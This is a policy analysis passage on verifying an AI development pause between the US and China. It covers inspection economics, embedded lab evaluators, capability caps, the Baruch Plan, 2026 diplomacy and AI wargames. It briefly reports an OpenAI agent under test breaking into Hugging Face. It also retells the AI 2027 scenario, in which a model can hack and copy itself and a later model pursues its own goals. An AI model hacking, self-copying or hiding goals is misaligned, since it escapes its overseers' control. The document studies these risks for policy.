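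Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. A follower that starts cheating after a year needs 8.6 months to catch up. One that starts after two years has 16 times as much computing power as when the pause began and needs only 5.7 months. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would therefore work in time if the follower cheated on the first day, but not if it started a year later.

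#### What it takes to deter a cheat

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough inspection. Each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its programme and both end up racing. If p is the probability of being caught in time, the expected value of cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p, which falls to the value of a mutual pause when p reaches about 32%.

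If inspectors make discoveries at an average rate of m per month, their chance of catching a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). When w shrinks, m has to rise to keep that chance the same, and inspections cost each country 27m. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, its gain from a pause compared with a race, so m can't exceed about 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need 6.9 months to have a 32% chance of catching a cheat. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but it would cost them more than the pause is worth.

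| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the period the model covers |
| Inspection costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |

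The last row matters most for the United States and China. A follower with equal computing power could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so a pause between near equals needs much cheaper inspection. Gan finds that such a pause could at least begin if inspection cost half as much. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a joint American and Chinese pause, which would have to last five years. Limiting the number of new chips as well is an obvious remedy, but Gan does not model it.

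The dates are only illustrative, because Gan chose the values of 2.5, 3.2 and 1 without evidence from real governments. A 32% chance of detection means that a country that cheated would go undetected about two times in three, a risk few defence ministries would accept. In the main example, a follower that cheats and overtakes the paused leader still loses the race to the final milestone after the leader restarts. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful, as it might be for a cyberattack.

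#### Leaks and new methods

Gan counts the money that inspection costs but not the secrets it gives away. A simpler formula in the same paper, which ignores the growth in chips, gives a rough idea of what the secrets might be worth. The follower's catch-up time is

ln(1 + u)/δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time imply a u of about 3.9 and a δ of about 13%. If inspections leaked so much that copying became twice as fast, the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about 8.

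A secret breakthrough would do even more damage. Suppose the follower finds a method that makes its computing power ten times as effective. Gan assumes research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the follower's own research would go about 3.2 times as fast. It could then catch up in about six months, too soon for the pause to hold in the main example.

### Evaluators in American laboratories

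American companies have begun to give outsiders internal access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees had almost the same access as its own staff. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the METR employees' reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

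OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements could shorten the delay that protects a cheat in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because evaluators who talk to researchers every week would learn of a broken promise long before it appeared in a published report. METR now works in both companies, so it is well placed to notice if one of them pulls far ahead. This access also makes it an attractive target for spies, and each company has to trust it not to pass anything on to the other.

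Redactions limit how much a rival can learn, but readers must then trust METR on much of what it concludes. A rival in San Francisco might trust METR, because it knows the organization and may want its own secrets redacted too.

Beijing has less reason to trust the evaluators' reports. Most evaluators are American and were chosen by the companies they evaluate, and Washington could pressure the evaluators or the companies to keep quiet. Evaluators also cannot rule out a secret government project somewhere else. A foreign government would probably believe an alarming report more readily than a reassuring one, since an American company has little to gain from letting an evaluator publish bad news about it. To be reassured, Beijing would want its own inspectors or inspectors from a neutral country, but American security officials would treat them as possible spies.

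A narrower arrangement looks more realistic. Inspectors could give only yes-or-no answers to a few agreed questions, such as whether a company's best internal model had passed a certain test. Someone would still have to make sure that the company had shown them its best model.

### Pacing and limits on capability

Amodei's September essay called for companies to pace the frontier, but they would need to decide what to limit. A cap on computing power is relatively easy to check, but a company with a better method could keep advancing without exceeding it. A cap on capability would cover progress from any source.

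Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a cap of this kind on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), laboratories would agree on how far AI could exceed human ability and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their proposal goes further than the White House Accord, which has outside auditors but no limit on capability.

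OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and gives a single number that companies could compare if they used the same text.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. This can make a model much better at research or hacking without making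 it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while making the advance its rivals feared.

Kaplan's objections are strong, but the exchange was useful because two competitors published or discussed a measure of their progress without handing over any weights or methods. A set of private tests covering research, hacking and other practical skills would probably work better than perplexity, though companies would have to agree on the tests and keep them out of training data.

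### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. A group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had concluded that inspections alone would not work, because much of the equipment that produces material for power stations can also produce it for bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Any uranium plant run by a country would then break the rules, whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge intentions.

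Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. He added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Americans would give up their bombs in stages as the controls came into force. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order: states would ban and destroy atomic weapons first, then work out the controls. In December the United Nations' atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

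Either order would have left one side exposed. Baruch's would have let foreigners survey Soviet mines and factories while only the United States had atomic bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to give up their bombs with no reliable way to tell whether the Soviets were building their own. The Americans would also still have known how to make a bomb after destroying every one they had.

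Soviet physicists working on a bomb started their first reactor in Moscow on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote. Stalin may never have intended to accept any plan that would have stopped their work, so better wording would probably not have saved the negotiations.

The United States and China are closer together in AI than the Americans and Soviets were in nuclear weapons in 1946, so a freeze would not require one side to disarm while the other had nothing to give up. But an international authority could not take ownership of ideas about how to train a model in the way it could try to control the world's few good uranium mines.

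### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and talked about AI each time. In Beijing in May they agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry wanted the two countries to promote AI's development and improve its governance. In Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), Chinese scholars asked whether the talks could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management.

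In Washington in September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should combine their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). He also called for human control of AI and joint work against its misuse. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to talk again in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

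The day after the visit, Trump seemed to reject the idea. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also compared fears about AI to the "hoax" of global warming. His remark about leading is a blunt version of Coe and Vaynman's argument. The country that is ahead has more to lose from openness, and Xi's proposal to combine strengths would probably help China more. But his argument does not apply to all safety work, since two countries can compare how they test models without sharing the models.

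Asia Times reported that some Chinese commentators, including state media, claimed Washington had wanted the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If each side takes the other's interest in safety as a sign of weakness, neither will want to seem too eager.

American officials kept working on the talks anyway. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

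Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi wanted closer coordination on AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump said he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures after all, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That promise would be very hard to verify, because an inspector would have to watch each army make its decisions.

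None of this lets either country find out whether the other has a secret breakthrough. The alert channel is for accidents, and a government whose laboratory had just succeeded would have no duty to use it. The channel might still help with a false alarm, if Beijing could ask about a rumour before acting on it. But that would depend on the other government answering, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

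Exchanging testing methods may be more valuable. If American and Chinese testers used the same tests, each government could understand what the other meant by a dangerous model, and they would have a common scale on which to set a limit. They could start without giving each other access to their data centres.

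## What wargames and scenarios add

Nobody has yet had to respond to a secret AGI breakthrough, but researchers and officials have rehearsed doing so through wargames and written scenarios. Players in a wargame act as governments or companies and react to one another's moves, while a scenario's author decides what every side does. Both methods make people work out details that formal models leave out, such as which allies a government would tell and when.

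Neither wargames nor scenarios can measure how likely an outcome is. If 20 games out of 40 ended in war, that would not show that the real chance of war is 50%, because the same people might have written the rules for all 40 games, and every player would have known that nobody would die. But a single game can reveal an option nobody had planned for, or show that two teams understood the same agreement differently.

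### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024. A game usually has 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. The teams race to build "radically transformative AI", which in the game means AGI or a similarly powerful set of AI services.

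Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two actions of any kind, such as signing a treaty or bribing a rival's researchers, and divides its research effort among projects. It commits before seeing the other teams' choices, and it can keep its actions or its research secret. A facilitator then works out all the results together, using dice and each team's scores for influence, armed force, cyber power and money. A team that builds the most advanced AI rolls dice to find out whether the AI is safe.

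The facilitators describe roughly how often things happened but don't give counts. In most games, players used underhanded tactics in private while condemning them in public. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events, and teams that had neglected security often learned near the end that a rival had taken their work. Late in the game, one bloc was surprisingly often ahead in research while the other was better at hacking. The bloc that was better at hacking could then wipe out the other's research lead, sometimes even when companies and governments had pooled their defences.

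In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In a few, someone used nuclear weapons. Several teams often reached the goal on the final turn, so nobody had a lead. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy its AI a chance to delay for safety. No team took it, although many players worked on AI risk or were training to.

The games that ended well usually involved cooperation between the two governments, and often a pause before AGI. Prospects were best when the governments recognised the danger early, built trust over years and signed a treaty with strong verification. The facilitators came to think that each side needs a guarantee of its independence if the other wins. But only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the AI jointly, and usually at least one team secretly broke it.

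#### How far to trust the results

The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, educated Europeans and North Americans, including those who played the Chinese government. Five of the games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

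Some of the findings also follow from the game's rules. Governments fell behind the companies because the designers set the game up that way unless a government acted early. Nationalisation was harder in the United States partly because facilitators made American players overcome simulated opposition from Congress or the courts. Players near the end of the game also have no future profits or relationships to protect. Future profits are a large part of the reason for restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models, so last-minute betrayal is probably more common in the game than it would be in reality.

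Building up armed forces seemed less destabilising than building up cyber power, possibly because teams armed in public but could prepare cyberattacks in secret. This observation is harder to attribute to the rules, and it fits Debs and Monteiro's argument that hidden investment is more dangerous than visible investment.

### Exercises with officials

RAND runs shorter games about a single crisis. It calls the method "The Day After" and used it first to study nuclear proliferation, then cyberwarfare in *Strategic Information Warfare*. In the AGI version, participants play the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and recommend a response. Girven, writing for RAND in October 2025, counted 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

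The scenario closest to a secret breakthrough is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes its two turns. In the first, American intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for help.

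Participants had to judge whether the Chinese timetable was realistic and whether the company's claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. Those who already thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. In terms of Abraham and colleagues' model, the two groups disagreed about how valuable it is to finish first and how dangerous it is to rush.

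RAND has used the same format for other emergencies. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents carry out a cyberattack. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report ten exercises, with 119 participants, about an AI-designed virus that escapes and causes a pandemic.

European officials have practised for crises in which they have less control over the technology. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each one, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers responding to large-scale cyberattacks that criminals had carried out with a fictional AI model, FlowGPT. The governments depended on what the model's developer chose to tell them. In Canada, the think tank CIGI held a full-day exercise in spring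 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments start assessing the most difficult scenarios immediately, but describes its findings as preliminary.

These exercises are better evidence than Intelligence Rising of how officials would behave, because some of the players do similar jobs in real life. But in Two Moonshots all the players are on the American side and the organisers decide what China does, so the exercise can show what American officials would argue about but not how China would react.

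### The story told in *AI 2027*

The best-known written scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April of that year. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

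In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain has an internal model, Agent-2, that triples the speed of its research on algorithms in January 2027. It keeps the model secret, partly because Agent-2 could hack into other computers and copy itself there. Only a small group at the company, a few dozen American officials and China's spies know what it can do. OpenBrain briefs the government in February because it wants to stay on good terms and expects officials to find out anyway. The president decides not to nationalise the company and asks for better security, but China steals the model's weights before the changes take effect.

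The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has already isolated its main data centre. American officials then join OpenBrain's security team, and its staff need security clearances. Britain hears nothing because OpenBrain's promise to share models with British testers before deployment didn't cover internal models. OpenBrain had defined deployment as public release. Any government with a similar agreement could check it for the same gap.

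By August, DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, but AI is making its research on algorithms 10 times faster, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain. The White House considers giving OpenBrain the data centres of other American companies and asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres. China tries to start treaty talks but fails.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, a whistleblower leaks a memo in October warning that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be pursuing goals of its own. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using it, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, and OpenBrain switches to models whose reasoning people can read. It then builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee, which gains enormous power over everyone else.

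#### Which steps have evidence behind them

| Step | What supports it | Closest real events by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China starts merging its AI research in mid-2026 | A judgement about Chinese leaders | Chinese companies were still separate and publishing weights |
| OpenBrain hides a model | Companies already used models before releasing them | Anthropic restricted Mythos, and all the leaders had unreleased models |
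| China steals the weights | A long history of spying, but the timing and success are guesses | Distillation, but no publicly known theft of a leading model's weights by a state |
| The US government tightens control | Existing laws and contracts, but the order of events is a guess | Export controls and secret reviews, but no takeover |
| An employee leaks a warning | Mostly judgement | The press named the companies behind the encryption findings |
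| A committee chooses how to proceed | Judgement alone | Nothing comparable |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues said their forecasts up to the end of 2026 were much better grounded than the later ones. They based the early forecasts mainly on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In their scenario, AI starts to speed up its own development in 2027, and they thought actual progress could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than the scenario shows.

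### How the forecasts have held up

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by Lifland and Kokotajlo in February 2026, found that measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. They raised the figure to about 75% in July, and judged that most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule.

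The scenario's estimate of the gap between countries was also close. It puts DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026, and Mahmood, a witness at a congressional hearing that April, put China about seven months behind. In July, an OpenAI agent under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to the congressional *Oversight letter to OpenAI*. The break-in resembles the hacking ability that worries OpenBrain in the scenario in January 2027, although breaking into one company is easier than surviving undetected afterwards.

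Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that it also predicted the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026 and "something like the fight over Fable". The scenario resembles the Fable dispute only loosely. In the story, officials tighten control over a secret model and are then alarmed by a theft, whereas in June real officials withdrew a public product over a reported jailbreak. The scenario also missed how much Washington and Beijing would talk to each other about AI in 2026.

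#### The authors' changing dates

When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion (runaway recursive self-improvement) had already moved to 2028, and that readers should treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. In July 2025, changes to the team's forecasting model made its median date for a superhuman coder 18 months later.

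The dates then moved closer again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed the dates only slightly but added estimates based on how much AI speeds up engineers and how much money it earns.

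The largest change came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group now thinks AI's speedup of research is about five months ahead of the scenario.

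That conclusion depends heavily on METR's study of Anthropic. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's test scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that speedup, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. But the 80% is METR's guess, and the redactions removed METR's evidence that more computing power could not explain the change.

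With METR's lowest estimate, 1.1, the same calculation gives a speed-up of only 1.08. The scenario put OpenBrain at about 1.25 in early 2026, because algorithmic progress there is 50% faster and makes up about half of all progress. So AI's actual contribution could be well above or well below the scenario's figure. The July grade of 75% doesn't show which, because it covers a wider set of measurements and is several months older.

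#### From forecast to plan

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to an interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions and use the extra decade for safety research and spreading power more widely. Even with the delay, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

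Semafor reported that people who favour faster AI development rejected the assumption that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. A reader commenting on the announcement objected that the plan does not consider that Washington might take over the AI companies, even though voters dislike the companies and politicians might compete to offer the most drastic solution. A takeover could make a deal with China easier to enforce at home, but China might see it as the start of a military project.

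### Why the same responses keep appearing

Both Intelligence Rising and *AI 2027* feature theft, broken agreements and growing government involvement. The two are not independent evidence, because their designers worry about similar risks, read much of the same research and focus on the United States and China. Other projects also draw on them. CFG, a European think tank, informally consulted the *AI 2027* team while writing its own scenarios.

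Evidence from outside the games supports some of these responses better than others. Spies sped up the Soviet bomb, and states struggle to verify agreements. There is less evidence that a government would launch a last-minute attack. The United States considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes but did not, and Burdette and Demelash think a preventive war over AGI is unlikely. The attacks in Intelligence Rising may be due more to the game having a final turn than to players behaving as governments would.

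The best-supported finding is that governments depend on developers for information. This came up among officials in Europe, participants in Two Moonshots wanted better ways to check a company's claims, and American officials had the same problem in 2026.

In Two Moonshots and *AI 2027*, the American developer tells its government about the breakthrough. Intelligence Rising lets companies hide their research, but its facilitators have not published separate results for games in which they do. A more useful experiment would give several groups of officials the same rumour about a company, which would have made a real breakthrough in only half of the games. This wouldn't give the probability of a war, but it would show how often officials can tell whether the breakthrough is real and what they do when they can't.
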